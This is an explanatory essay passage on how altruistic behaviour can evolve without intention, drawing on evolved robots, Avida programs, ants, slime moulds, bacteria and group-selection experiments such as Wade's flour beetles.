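| Eight clones | 28 | 1 |
| Seven clones and one other robot | 21 | 0.75 |
| Six clones and two other robots | 15 | 0.54 |
| Two sets of three clones and one set of two | 7 | 0.25 |
| Eight unrelated robots | 0 | 0 |

Hamilton's rule, *rb* > *c*, can also be written *r* > *c*/*b*. Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 populations for each combination, 500 in all.

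A simplified case shows how sharing could spread under this scoring. Suppose a kept item is worth 1 point and a shared one 4, every robot delivers one item, and each group has seven clones and one other robot. While sharing is rare, nearly all robots keep their items and score 1. When a new genome for sharing fills the seven clone places in a group, each of those robots receives 4/7 of a point from each of its six clones, or about 3.4 points. When the genome fills only the single place, that robot scores nothing. Seven in eight robots with the genome are among clones, so the average for all robots with the genome is 3 points, 2 more than the others score. This lead equals *rb* − *c*, or 0.75 × 4 − 1. Sharing is still altruistic, because any one of these robots would have scored 1 point more by keeping its item.

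Because their genomes were random, the robots at first shared about half of the items they delivered. Wherever *r* was greater than *c*/*b*, sharing rose until robots shared nearly everything, and wherever *r* was smaller, it fell almost to zero. Mutation kept a little variety in both cases. In the four combinations where *r* equalled *c*/*b*, sharing stayed near one half on average but drifted up in some populations and down in others, and populations varied more than ten times as much as in the other combinations. The rule predicts this drift, since selection favours neither behaviour when *r* and *c*/*b* are equal.

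The rule predicted whether sharing would increase or decrease even without the small fitness differences that Nowak and colleagues considered necessary. More than 40 per cent of the mutations that Waibel and colleagues tested in evolved robots changed foraging performance by over a quarter, and in nearly 60 per cent of cases a mutation's effect depended on which variant the robot had of another gene. Nowak and colleagues also required effects to add up, and the scoring ensured that they did, because sharing an item had the same cost *c* and benefit *b* however many other robots shared.

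Nothing in these robots could have represented the benefit to others. Four sensors detected objects a few centimetres away, and two detected the colour of the walls. None registered relatedness, the values of *b* and *c*, or any robot's score. The network had no memory, so its output depended only on the current sensor readings. When a robot shared, the simulation credited the points to other robots, and nothing changed in the arena that the sharer could have detected. A robot also could not single out its clones, because all the robots looked alike and started from random positions.

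Whether a robot shared food depended only on how an output was set when it delivered an item. MIT Technology Review's May 2011 report on the work said that robots could share food "to help ensure that one of their robo-brethren survived", which wrongly suggests that the robots intended to keep each other alive.

### Digital organisms that aim their help

The sharing robots helped whoever was in their group. Researchers have studied more selective help in Avida, a virtual world of computer programs that copy themselves. Each program occupies one cell of a grid, and its offspring take over nearby cells, replacing any program already there. Programs that run faster copy themselves sooner, so they tend to spread.

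In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) added instructions that mutation could insert into a program's genome. One made the program donate energy to a neighbouring parent or offspring; the donor lost 5 units and the recipient gained 50. Another made the same donation to a random neighbour, and a third did nothing and served as a control. By the end of the experiment, programs were each donating to kin almost the maximum of 100 times. They donated at random less often than they ran the control instruction, so selection had worked against indiscriminate help. It did so even though offspring settled beside their parents, which made many neighbours relatives. This is consistent with Peter Taylor's finding that limited movement alone need not favour altruism.

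When Clune and colleagues added an instruction to donate only to programs more than 85 per cent genetically identical to the donor, it largely displaced donation to kin. It targeted donations more reliably, because a parent or offspring could differ a good deal from the donor. They next added a version of Dawkins's green beard, an instruction to donate only to programs that used the same instruction. It failed, although they had expected it to win because its donations always went to other programs that used it. A program qualified to receive these donations after making just one, and programs evolved to give little more than that minimum. Raising the qualifying number to 25, 50 or 100 raised donations to about that number and no further. The green beard beat the other instructions only when the qualifying number was 100, or when programs donated solely to those that gave exactly as often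 as they did.

Clune and colleagues wrote that an altruist gene "would like to have perfect genetic information" about possible recipients, and acknowledged that this wording was anthropomorphic. In literal terms, instructions left more copies of themselves when their benefits more often reached programs that also carried them. The Avida software compared the programs' genomes, so the programs did not work out who their relatives were.

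In *Suicidal selection*, Vostinar, Goldsby and Ofria (2019) gave programs on the same platform access to an instruction that, one time in twenty, destroyed the program that ran it and made close relatives nearby run five times faster. After about 2,000 generations, 12.5 per cent of programs were using the instruction. In control populations, where it was equally deadly but did nothing for relatives, only 0.09 per cent used it. The two treatments differed in nothing else, so the benefit to kin must explain the higher use. A version that slowed down unrelated neighbours instead of speeding up kin also spread, though to only 7 per cent.

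### Why the robots did not return favours

*Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* (André and Nolfi, 2016) tested whether unrelated robots would evolve to return favours, as Axelrod and Hamilton's model suggests they could. The simulated robots foraged in pairs and occasionally got stuck, which turned them from green to blue. A stuck robot came free five times faster if its partner moved close and waited, but the partner lost foraging time. Selection depended only on how much food each robot gathered.

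André and Nolfi first gave the robots no memory and let them evolve for 500 generations, paired with either unrelated robots or clones. They also tested the robots with partners the robots could not see, to measure how often they would free a partner by accident. Clones evolved to free each other at almost four times this chance rate. Unrelated robots helped at less than a sixth of the chance rate, because they had evolved to avoid stuck partners, since bumping into one reduced their fitness.

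The robots then received an extra input that recorded how often their partner had freed them when they were stuck. This gave them the information that reciprocity requires, and they kept the same partner throughout a trial. After 2,000 generations with unrelated partners, they still hardly helped, and the help they had received did not affect their behaviour.

André and Nolfi ruled out two possible explanations. The network could produce reciprocal behaviour, since they obtained efficient reciprocators when they bred for it by rewarding robots for helping when the memory input was high and penalising them for helping when it was low. Reciprocity was also advantageous in this environment. When they added about one reciprocator per generation to evolving populations, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and helping became fairly common.

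Reciprocity was hard to reach by mutation. André and Nolfi bred 62 reciprocating genomes to resemble a selfish one as closely as possible, and the closest still differed from it in 15 genes. Robots with only some of the necessary changes did badly. Some were so attracted to their partners that they neglected to feed, and others ran into their partners and could not get away. Selection could not gradually improve these clumsy robots, because returning favours is an advantage only if enough other robots already do it. Helping between clones does not face this obstacle, because a robot that helps slightly better has a partner that does too.

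André and Nolfi tried two ways around the problem. They started some populations with robots that always helped, but when partners were unrelated, helping disappeared before any robots evolved to be selective about it. They let other populations evolve first with clones as partners half the time, but reciprocity did not evolve there either. The results come from one artificial task, and André and Nolfi accept that reciprocity has evolved in some animals. Their explanation fits how rare reciprocity seems to be, and it exposes a gap in models such as Axelrod and Hamilton's, which assume that a single mutation could produce tit for tat.

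### Whether the experimenters supplied the intention

A critic could reply that the intention came from the people who designed all these robots and programs. Winfield (2024) lends this some support in *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, arguing that evolutionary robotics models artificial selection, as practised by farmers, and would be more accurately called "robot husbandry". Waibel and colleagues may therefore have bred altruistic robots much as shepherds bred sheepdogs.

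The scoring rule makes it unlikely that Waibel and colleagues were breeding for helpfulness. They bred from robots with many points, and a robot lost points whenever it shared. Its total counted the items it kept and its portion of what others shared with it, but not the help it gave. The total therefore measured only the robot's own success, although the paper calls it "inclusive fitness", which might suggest a reward for benefiting relatives. Under the same rule and with the same values of *b* and *c*, sharing took over in some populations and nearly disappeared in others, depending on how many clones were in each group. André and Nolfi, by contrast, did reward their robots for conditional help, which never evolved without that reward.

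The experimenters still strongly influenced the outcome. They built the sharing output, chose the group structure and knew from Hamilton's rule what to expect. Their plans explain why the simulation had the conditions for altruism, but did not give the robots or the selection process any intentions. In nature, similar conditions can arise without anyone arranging them, for example when young animals settle near their birthplace.

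Some experiments use no score. In Avida, programs spread by copying themselves. In 2011, Montanier and Bredeche's *Surviving the Tragedy of Commons* also did without a score, using 100 simulated robots. Each robot continually broadcast slightly mutated copies of its genome to any robots nearby. At the end of a fixed lifetime, it deleted its own genome and picked one at random from those it had received, so a genome lasted only if it reached other robots. Robots that ran out of energy stopped and lost their genomes. The more a robot ate of a food item, the longer the item took to grow back.

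If food grew back quickly, the robots took almost all they could. When the longest delay before food regrew was 100 time steps or more, they evolved to leave some energy they had room to store, which kept more food available to everyone. Restraint roughly doubled when robots chose the received genome most similar to their last one, a change that favoured relatives. This is weaker evidence of altruism than the sharing experiment, because Montanier and Bredeche measured the energy a robot gave up, not the copies of its genome that it lost. A robot that held back may also have benefited itself when food grew back sooner. The complaint about scoring does not apply here, because nobody ranked the robots. A 2013 follow-up, *Evolution of altruism and spatial dispersion*, found that altruism was strongly correlated with how the robots spread out in space, although other interactions in the simulated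 ecosystem could obscure the connection.

### From robots to animals

Martin Nowak, quoted as a sceptic in MIT Technology Review, objected that the sharing experiment could not show whether Hamilton's rule makes correct predictions for real organisms. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of the rule, because *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* (Van Veelen, 2018) shows that the rule cannot fail when the effects of helping are the same whatever others do, which is how Waibel and colleagues set up their points. The experiment did confirm that a population with complicated genetics and random mutations would reach the outcome the rule predicts.

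In nature, the costs and benefits of helping are unlikely to simply add up in most social interactions, according to *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* (2016). Most field studies have not dealt with this. Van Veelen points out that many of them estimate costs and benefits with statistical methods that assume additive effects, so they could not detect a real failure of Hamilton's rule. Winfield notes that robots also evolve in bare, unchanging arenas and from a first generation that people designed by hand. The sharing robots, for instance, started with the ability to share and only had to evolve the tendency to use it.

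These limitations matter less for the question of intention, because one clear case is enough to show that altruism can evolve without it, and the sharing robots are such a case. They cannot show that animals lack motives, because selection can also produce richer inner states where these improve performance. Floreano and Keller describe robots that had to return to a nest to recharge their batteries. After 200 generations, the best of them explored widely and came back with about a tenth of their charge left. Their networks had evolved an internal representation of their location, resembling the "place cells" in a rat's brain, and combined it with the battery level to time the return. These small networks came to represent location because doing so helped the robots keep running. In an animal that must work out what its young need, selection for helping might likewise favour a state that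 represents that need and moves the parent to meet it.

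## What happens inside ants and microbes that sacrifice themselves

Nobody can yet inspect an ant, or even a bacterium, as completely as they can inspect the sharing robots. But for several organisms that die or take risks for others, researchers have worked out what triggers the behaviour, and in some cases they have triggered it when it benefited nobody.

### How an infected pupa comes to smell different

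An infected pupa of *Lasius neglectus* could smell different without having evolved to do so. The odour might come from the fungus or be a by-product of the pupa's immune response. It would then be a cue rather than a signal, because it would inform workers without having evolved for its effect on them. Earlier work had found that four hydrocarbons, waxy compounds on the body surface, were more abundant on pupae that workers had unpacked from their cocoons. When experimenters removed the hydrocarbons, workers left the pupae alone. Workers evidently respond to these compounds, but the compounds could be either a cue or a signal.

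Dawson and colleagues reasoned that if the scent is a signal and takes resources to make, pupae should produce it only when workers are there to respond. They rolled each pupa in liquid containing fungal spores or, as a control, in the same liquid without spores. They waited three days for any infection to take hold, then either kept the pupa alone or put two workers with it. They froze pupae at intervals over the next 42 hours and analysed the compounds on their surfaces.

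Workers' own hydrocarbons rub off on the brood they tend, which could have produced a false result. So for three weeks beforehand, the team fed the workers sugar made with carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. Any excess carbon-13 on a pupa must have come from a worker, so the team could subtract the workers' contribution.

Two hydrocarbons, C33:2 and C33:1, increased only in infected pupae that had workers with them. The hydrocarbons are named for their 33 carbon atoms and their number of double bonds, two in the first and one in the second.

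| Treatment of worker pupae | Pupae in the scent analysis | C33:2 and C33:1 | Immune genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with workers | 133 | raised | raised |
| Infected, alone | 69 | not raised | raised |
| Sham, with workers | 57 | not raised | not raised |
| Sham, alone | 64 | not raised | not raised |

The scent analysis covered 323 worker pupae. The team repeated the experiment with another 117 and measured the activity of three immune genes, one that detects a pathogen, one that regulates the response and one that attacks the invader. Infection raised the activity of all three, and the presence of workers made no difference. Infected pupae kept alone had the immune response without the scent, so the scent is not simply a by-product of that response, at least judging by these three genes. Pupae with more fungus did not have more of the two hydrocarbons, so the fungus is unlikely to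 be their source.

To test whether the scent causes unpacking, Dawson and colleagues washed the surface compounds off infected pupae that workers had unpacked and applied them to healthy brood. Other healthy brood received compounds from sham-treated pupae that workers had left in their cocoons. Workers more often unpacked the brood that carried the scent of infected pupae, but the statistical support is borderline for the 140 worker pupae tested. The one-sided p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large in the predicted direction if the scent had no effect, was 0.0496, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test, which counts differences in either direction, would roughly double the p-value and put it above the threshold. The result for the 73 queen pupae was clearer (one-sided p = 0.0145). Within four hours, workers had unpacked 5 of the 35 queen pupae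 that carried the scent and 1 of the 38 others.

The evidence that the scent triggers unpacking is therefore weaker than the evidence that pupae produce it only when other ants are present, although the earlier experiment with removed hydrocarbons supports the scent's role as a trigger. Each healthy pupa also received compounds from about three donors, more than it would carry in nature. It is still unclear which compounds matter. A synthetic version of one form of C33:1, which makes honeybees remove brood from their cells, had no effect when the team applied it to 41 ant pupae.

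Queen pupae did not produce the scent. The team analysed 103 of them and found no difference in scent between the four treatments, although the infected queens had received about ten times as many spores as the much smaller worker pupae. The queens may not be cheating, even though a young queen has future offspring to lose, because they seem better able to control the infection. Immune genes were 35 per cent more active in healthy queen pupae than in healthy worker pupae. The amount of fungus in infected queens peaked and then fell almost threefold, while it kept rising in infected workers.

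Dawson and colleagues conclude that pupae produce the scent only when they fail to control an infection. The comparison between queens and workers fits this, but the two castes differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested queen pupae with an infection they cannot control. It is also somewhat surprising that the most heavily infected worker pupae did not produce the most scent. Perhaps the scent depends on a threshold that most infected workers had already passed.

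The paper says that pupae "actively signal" their disease and that the change in scent is under "dynamic host control". Both phrases mean that the pupa's body regulates the scent, producing more of it in some circumstances than in others. Sweating is active in the same sense, because the body raises and lowers it as the temperature changes, without anyone deciding to sweat. The pupa's body must register that workers are near, perhaps through touch or the workers' odour, but the experiments did not test how.

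The ultimate explanation, past selection, also accounts for when the scent appears. Workers destroy the pupa while the fungus is still incubating and cannot infect them, so the colony avoids an outbreak at little risk. Since a fatally infected pupa loses almost nothing by dying sooner, Hamilton's rule requires only slight relatedness. This may matter here because the ants came from supercolonies with many queens, where nestmates can be less closely related than the daughters of a single mother. If pupae gave off the scent at every infection, the colony would also lose brood that could have recovered, so selection would favour pupae that produced it only when they could not recover.

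### Why some ants rescue and others do not

An adult ant does far more than a pupa, so its help could more plausibly involve something like a motive. Workers of some species dig and pull to free nestmates trapped in collapsed sand. The trigger can be quite specific. Jaimes-Nino, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants*, cite earlier findings that workers of the desert ant *Cataglyphis piliscapa* rescue trapped nestmates that can move but not those that experimenters have immobilised by cooling. In an African ant that hunts termites, two sulphur compounds from glands in the jaws trigger the rescue of injured nestmates.

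Some workers help a nestmate in trouble, while others walk past. Jaimes-Nino and colleagues compared the two groups in a related species, *Cataglyphis niger* (spelled *C. nigra* in their paper). They tied a worker down in a sandy arena and let its nestmates in for 15 minutes. They classed a worker as a rescuer if it bit and pulled the captive or dug around it for at least five seconds, and as a non-rescuer if it came within five centimetres but did none of these things. They then froze the ants and measured gene activity in the antennae and three parts of the brain. They used 28 ants from seven colonies and pooled them in pairs, which gave seven samples from rescuers and seven from non-rescuers.

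In the mushroom bodies, brain structures that combine information from the senses, 15 genes were more active in rescuers. Two of these probably encode proteins that bind odours, and others have known roles in immunity or in making a hormone. When the team analysed the other tissues separately, one further gene differed in activity in the part of the brain that handles vision, and none did in the antennae or the rest of the brain. An analysis of all the tissues together found nine genes that differed, three of them already among the 15. The paper's abstract describes all nine as more active in rescuers, but its results list one as less active. Many more genes in the mushroom bodies, 463, differed in activity according to which colony an ant came from.

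Rescuers reached the captive about four minutes sooner than the others and slowed down near it, although they were not significantly larger or fatter and walked about as far and as fast. This suggests they were more responsive to something the captive gave off, which would fit the differences in odour-related genes.

The correlation shows that rescuers' brains differed from non-rescuers' brains at the time of the test, but not that any of the genes makes an ant rescue. Jaimes-Nino and colleagues argue that rescuing did not cause the differences, because they froze rescuers almost at once and gene activity usually takes at least 20 minutes to respond to an event. This is a good argument, but a third factor could still be responsible. An ant's age, its usual job or a recent infection might affect both its gene activity and its readiness to rescue. Infection is a plausible candidate because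 several of the genes belong to the immune system. To settle the matter, researchers would have to alter a gene's activity and see whether rescuing changed.

In *Why not every ant helps*, from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz, senior author Susanne Foitzik says that "the willingness to help" is linked to gene activity. Willingness here means that an ant pulled or dug within 15 minutes. Two ants that behave differently in the same surroundings must differ internally, whether or not either has an intention. The gene study therefore does not show whether a rescuer wants to free its nestmate. Testing that requires experiments like those done on rats ("How researchers test whether an animal means to help").

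The ultimate explanation is again that rescue helps relatives. Digging takes time and exposes the rescuer to predators, but the freed ant is usually kin and can go on working for the colony. Selection also requires heritable differences, and in *C. piliscapa* a worker's tendency to rescue depends partly on which male was its father.

### Amoebae that die as a stalk

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, or social amoeba, lives in soil and leaf litter as separate cells that eat bacteria. It has no brain in which a motive could arise. When food runs out, some of the starving cells release pulses of the molecule cyclic AMP. *Secreted Cyclic Di-GMP Induces Stalk Cell Differentiation in the Eukaryote Dictyostelium discoideum* describes how nearby cells move towards it and release more. The population streams together into a mound, which becomes a crawling slug. Within about 24 hours of starvation,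 the slug has turned into a ball of spores on a thin stalk. Roughly 80 per cent of the cells become spores. The other 20 per cent form the stalk and other supporting parts and leave no descendants, according to *The Cellular and Developmental Roles of Cullins, Neddylation, and the COP9 Signalosome*.

Chemical exchanges between the cells help determine which of them die. According to Masroni, Koay and colleagues (2025) in *Sociobiology meets oncology*, cells that are becoming spores produce a substance called DIF-1, which turns some of the other cells into future stalk cells. These then make a second substance, cyclic di-GMP, which completes the change. The cells build the stalk and die in it. Chance differences may also matter, since *DIF-1 induces the basal disc of the Dictyostelium fruiting body* notes that cells are already biased towards one fate or the other while still feeding and growing.

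After four to six hours of starvation, the cells are largely committed and no longer quickly resume growth if food returns, as *Prestalk-like positioning of de-differentiated cells in the social amoeba Dictyostelium discoideum* reports. A cell that ends up in the stalk has responded to hunger and to its neighbours' chemicals, neither of which carries information about where the spores will land.

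The stalk helps because spores held higher up disperse better. Suppose 100 genetically identical cells gather and 20 of them form the stalk. The 80 spores will do better than 100 spores lying on the ground if the stalk makes each one more than 1.25 times as likely to found a new population. For a group of clones, a fairly modest improvement in dispersal is therefore enough to make up for the loss of the stalk cells.

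Groups that mix strains are more vulnerable to exploitation. If two strains contribute 50 cells each and one of them supplies the whole stalk, that strain is left with 30 spores against the other's 50, and the stalk lifts all the spores to the same height. Biologists call the second strain a cheater, though it need not deceive anyone. Several things limit the cheater's advantage. Related cells tend to stay close together, and some strains suppress spore formation in cheaters. Cells also join preferentially with kin because proteins on their surface bind to matching proteins on other cells, which requires no notion of kinship.

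### Bacteria that burst

Some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* produce colicins, toxins that kill closely related strains. To release them, a cell makes a protein that breaks open its own membrane, which kills the cell. When such a strain grows alone, only a small fraction of its cells normally switch on the colicin genes. In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) investigated how many do so under attack.

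Granato and Foster used two fluorescent markers to distinguish cells that had burst from cells killed by the rival's toxin. One lit up when a cell's colicin genes were active. The other was a dye that entered cells that had broken their own membranes but not cells the toxin had killed. They followed nearly 8,000 individual cells this way.

The rival's toxin damages the cell's DNA, and the cell's general emergency response to DNA damage also switches on its colicin genes. The gene for the protein that bursts the cell sits behind a stop sequence, so the cell makes much of that protein only when the genes are very strongly switched on. Colicin builds up inside the cell for about 50 minutes before the membrane gives way.

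The proportion of cells that burst depended on the dose of the rival's toxin. At the highest concentration only 6 per cent burst, because most cells died first. At a hundredth of that concentration, 85 per cent burst. At still lower concentrations the proportion fell to 22 per cent, and more cells recovered and divided. In dense colonies growing next to a rival, about 94 per cent of the bacterial mass a fraction of a millimetre from the edge had burst within eight hours.

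DNA damage from any source triggers the cells' fatal counterattack, although an observer might suppose that they fight back only when they have no hope of survival. Some colicins kill by making holes in the membrane, and these don't trigger the response even though they are just as deadly. Researchers also routinely switch on the colicin genes when no rival is present, using mitomycin C, a chemical that damages DNA.

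To find out how much bursting reduces a cell's reproduction, Granato and Foster exposed a strain without colicin genes to the same toxin. At the dose that had caused the most bursting, the great majority of these cells died anyway. Bursting therefore hardly reduces a cell's reproduction, while its clonemates further back may benefit from the damage to the rival. Like the ant pupa's scent, it is not a very clear case of biological altruism. Bursting may reduce reproduction more for the few cells that burst when no rival is present.

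*E. coli* carries its colicin genes on plasmids, small loops of DNA that can sometimes pass from one cell to another, so selection could favour a plasmid's spread even at the expense of the bacteria that carry it. However, the plasmids Granato and Foster studied could not transfer between cells, and in another species, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the genes for suicidal toxin release are on the main chromosome.

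### Ants that carry out the living

Removing corpses is a less dramatic form of help, though a worker that handles a dead nestmate risks catching whatever killed it. The behaviour can easily be triggered when there is no corpse. Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958), in *Chemical Releasers of Necrophoric Behavior in Ants*, studied the harvester ant *Pogonomyrmex badius*, whose workers carry a nestmate's body to a refuse pile once it has decomposed for a day or more. They soaked corpses in acetone, put some of the extract on small squares of paper and left these near the nest. In all three trials, the first worker to find a treated square carried it to the refuse pile.

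Removing the chemicals had the opposite effect. Wilson and colleagues soaked three corpses in acetone for one to three weeks. Workers then licked and chewed the corpses, and carried one into the nest. When the team put corpse extract back on one of the three, the workers that had been licking it took it to the refuse pile.

Three times, the team put the extract on live workers. Nestmates picked up the treated ants, which were walking about normally, and carried them to the refuse pile. The treated ants folded their legs, as workers do when others carry them to a new nest site. Then they walked home, and nestmates carried them out again. This went on for an hour or two.

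People usually tell this story about oleic acid, a fatty acid that builds up in dead insects, as Wilson did in an interview published by LAist. But in the 1958 paper, the team put corpse extract, which is a mixture, on the live ants. They tested pure oleic acid on paper squares and other small objects, which workers invariably treated as corpses. When Gordon (1983), in *Dependence of Necrophoric Response to Oleic Acid on Social Context*, put pure oleic acid on live workers of the same species, the effect was much weaker. Nestmates carried to the refuse pile 2 of the 15 ants that Gordon had first chilled, as Wilson had suggested, and none of the 9 that she had not.

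Gordon also found that the response to treated paper was less fixed than Wilson and colleagues had thought. Workers took 45 per cent of the papers to the refuse pile and 49 per cent into the nest, as if they were food. They usually took the papers to the refuse pile when many of the ants outside were working on refuse or nest maintenance, and into the nest when many were feeding or gathered in groups. Gordon proposed that an ant deals with the paper according to the job it is already doing. The behaviour is therefore more flexible than a single reflex, but it still depends only on the smell and the ant's current activity.

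Other insects also respond to signs of life. Soldiers of one social aphid push out freshly killed aphids that experimenters have treated with linoleic acid, another fatty acid, but seldom do this to live ones treated the same way. *Linoleic acid as corpse recognition signal in a social aphid* suggests that movement suppresses the response. According to *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* (Sun, Haynes and Zhou, 2018), live Argentine ant workers carry two compounds that mask the smell that triggers removal. These fade within 40 minutes of death, so nestmates can remove a body before it has decomposed much.

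Removing corpses benefits ants mainly by protecting them from disease. Diez, Lejeune and Detrain (2014), in *Keep the nest clean*, followed colonies of red ants for 50 days and prevented some colonies from removing corpses normally. From the eighth day, adult workers survived better in the colonies that could remove them normally. Workers don't need to detect disease to provide this protection, and they also remove nestmates that died of other causes. Willeput and Detrain (2026), in *Prophylaxis in ant societies*, compared how quickly 17 colonies removed the corpses of healthy ants killed by freezing. One cue for removal is the smell of fatty acids, which bodies release as they decay. Woodlice, cockroaches and other arthropods that gather in groups but have no worker caste avoid the same smell, so ants may have inherited a sensitivity to it that evolved before their ancestors lived in colonies.

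People with clear intentions make mistakes too, so the harvester ants' mistake does not prove that they have no idea of a clean nest. But a person who saw a supposed corpse walk back in would normally think again, whereas the ants kept removing the same live nestmates. This suggests that the smell mattered more than the outcome, but it is not conclusive, because different workers may have made each trip.

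Behaviour can depend closely on circumstances even when nothing in the organism represents its benefit. Pupae produce their scent only when they are infected and have company, and bacteria burst mainly at doses of toxin that would kill them anyway. In the bacteria, a response to DNA damage and a high threshold are enough to produce this timing, though an observer who saw an animal help at such suitable moments might think it understood what the help was for. Selection could adjust the threshold because strains that burst too readily or too rarely left fewer descendants.

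## How natural selection differs from planning

An engineer designing a bacterium could also have chosen a sensible threshold for bursting. By planning, the engineer could imagine an outcome, such as a colony that survives an attack, and use it to compare thresholds before any cell had died. Under natural selection, cells with various thresholds had to live and die before one threshold could become common.

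A planner can also accept a loss now for a later gain, but selection cannot favour a variant because of what its descendants might become. This is why André and Nolfi's robots never evolved to return favours when selection depended only on food, although rewarding partial progress let the two researchers breed robots that did.

The same limitation can affect anatomy. A nerve to the giraffe's voice box runs from the brain down the neck, loops around an artery near the heart and runs back up, a detour of several metres. In the giraffe's distant fish-like ancestors, the equivalent route was short. As necks grew longer, the nerve grew with them. No small change would have moved it to the other side of the artery, whereas an engineer would have redesigned the route.

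Some animals give up something now for a later benefit. A squirrel that buries a nut forgoes a meal, and selection can favour burying because squirrels that buried nuts in the past survived more winters. Selection involves no foresight, though the squirrel may have some.

The difference between natural selection and planning matters in practice because selection does not always reach the result a planner would have chosen. Some of the best-studied cases come from the debate about helping behaviour.

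### Restraint for the good of the group

In *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour* (1962), Wynne-Edwards proposed that many animals limit their own breeding so that their group does not exhaust its food. He suggested that animals gauge their numbers at gatherings, such as the evening flights of starlings, and breed less when numbers are high. In his view, groups without such restraint had overused their food and died out. A planner in charge of a group might well limit its breeding in this way.

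The biologist George Williams replied in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966) that selection within each group would generally undermine such an arrangement. Suppose restrained birds leave 2 young each, but one bird in a hundred has a variant that makes it leave 3. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each young bird inherits its type from one parent. The ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds then grows by half every generation. Unrestrained birds are in the majority after 12 generations and make up more than 99 per cent of the population after 23.

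Unrestrained birds can still outbreed restrained ones during a famine. If only a third of the young survive, restrained birds leave an average of 0.67 surviving young and unrestrained birds leave 1, so the ratio of unrestrained to restrained birds still grows by half. A planner could have foreseen the famine and kept the population down. Selection favours restraint only if the famine harms unrestrained birds, or their relatives, more than it harms others.

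Restraint might still persist if whole groups of unrestrained animals died out quickly enough. The biologist John Maynard Smith modelled this in 1976, treating lack of restraint as something that spreads between groups like an infection. A single unrestrained migrant can start the takeover of a group, which later dies out. If lack of restraint spreads from each such group to more than one other group on average before the group dies out, restraint disappears from the population.

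Migration therefore strongly affects group selection. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that make group selection most effective: small groups of close relatives, little migration between them, and no survivors when a group fails. Most biologists think this combination is rare. Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, measured the effect of migration in the virtual world Avida. Programs gained most by doing the best-rewarded of five tasks, but the groups that performed the widest range of tasks multiplied. When all offspring stayed in their parents' group, groups evolved to perform 4.5 of the tasks on average. The average fell to 3.0 when 5 per cent of offspring moved to another group, and to 2.1 when 20 per cent did.

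Williams also proposed that biologists should assume the simplest kind of selection is enough to explain an adaptation until they have clear evidence that it is not, a rule Goodnight (2005) quotes in *Multilevel selection*. In practice, this means looking for a benefit to the individual before invoking a benefit to the group. For example, a bird that lays few eggs might be leaving food for others, or it might raise more young that way because it can feed them properly.

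These explanations make different predictions about a bird given extra chicks. It should raise more young if it was holding back for the group, but not if its usual brood is the best for its own reproduction. Christopher Perrins tested this with swifts, which normally have two or three chicks, by adding chicks to make broods of four. He reported in 1964 that the enlarged broods produced fewer surviving young. In some other species, parents can raise the extra chicks. That does not necessarily support Wynne-Edwards, because a parent that wears itself out may be less likely to survive and breed again.

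Goodnight thinks selection between groups is important but still counts Wynne-Edwards's theory of self-regulation among the "dismal failures" of group-level explanation. Restraint can evolve, as it did in Montanier and Bredeche's robots when food grew back slowly. But a benefit to the group does not explain restraint without an account of how restrained individuals, or their relatives, came to leave more descendants.

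### What happened when someone selected groups

In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade created the conditions for group selection in the laboratory, using the red flour beetle *Tribolium castaneum*. Each treatment had 48 colonies. He started each colony with 16 adults and counted the adults after 37 days. In one treatment he used the largest colonies to found the next 48, and in another he used the smallest. In a control treatment every colony founded one successor, so there was no selection between colonies.

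After nine rounds, colonies in the large-population treatment averaged 178 adults and those in the small-population treatment averaged 20. The control colonies meanwhile shrank from over 200 adults to about 50, which Wade attributed to selection among individuals within them. Choosing the largest colonies therefore seems mainly to have prevented such a decline.

Someone planning a colony of 20 beetles might have them lay fewer eggs. According to Goldsby and colleagues, Wade's beetles became more cannibalistic when he selected for small colonies and less cannibalistic when he selected for large ones. Flour beetles eat eggs and other young stages of their own species. Eating an egg reduces the later number of adults as much as not laying one, but the two have opposite effects on the beetle's own reproduction. A beetle that lays fewer eggs tends to leave fewer offspring, whereas one that eats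 other beetles' eggs gets a meal and reduces competition. *Cannibalism in invasive, native and biocontrol populations of the harlequin ladybird* identifies these as the two main benefits of cannibalism. Selection between groups and selection within them, the two parts of the Price equation, could therefore both favour cannibalism when Wade selected for small colonies.

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the experiment to warn against expecting selection to find the solution a considerate person would choose. The warning is sound, but Wade's summary only partly supports his account of the results. Yudkowsky writes that the beetles adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae". Wade's summary does not mention the victims' sex, and it attributes the differences in colony size only partly to cannibalism. The beetles' fecundity, development time and body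 weight had also changed, so egg-laying may have played a part after all.

The experiment was also evidence against the view that group selection is always weak, since the colonies responded within three or four generations. Goodnight suggests two reasons for this rapid response. Wade founded each new colony from a single old one, so differences between colonies could build up, whereas many earlier models mixed all the survivors each generation. Colony size also depends on how members affect one another, and selection among individuals does not act effectively on such interactions.

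A breeder's plans can also fail because of interactions between individuals. According to *Experimental studies of group selection* (2000), breeding from individual plants with a large leaf area produced plants with a smaller leaf area. A likely explanation is that some plants grow large by suppressing their neighbours, so their descendants all suppress one another.

Hens pose a similar problem, because a hen may lay more eggs than its cagemates partly by pecking them. William Muir therefore bred from the most productive cages instead of the most productive hens. Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, report that between the second and sixth generations, mortality fell from 68 to 8.8 per cent and eggs per hen rose from 91 to 237.

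Goodnight lists a dozen laboratory studies of group selection that all found a significant response, but the list omits an experiment on a small live-bearing fish that found none. Marín, Wade and colleagues count 280 studies in the laboratory and the wild as support for selection at more than one level, but they include any study that measured selection at different levels, and in several, selection among individuals was stronger. The evidence shows that selection between groups can be powerful, but it does not show that animals commonly restrain their breeding for the group, as Wynne-Edwards claimed.

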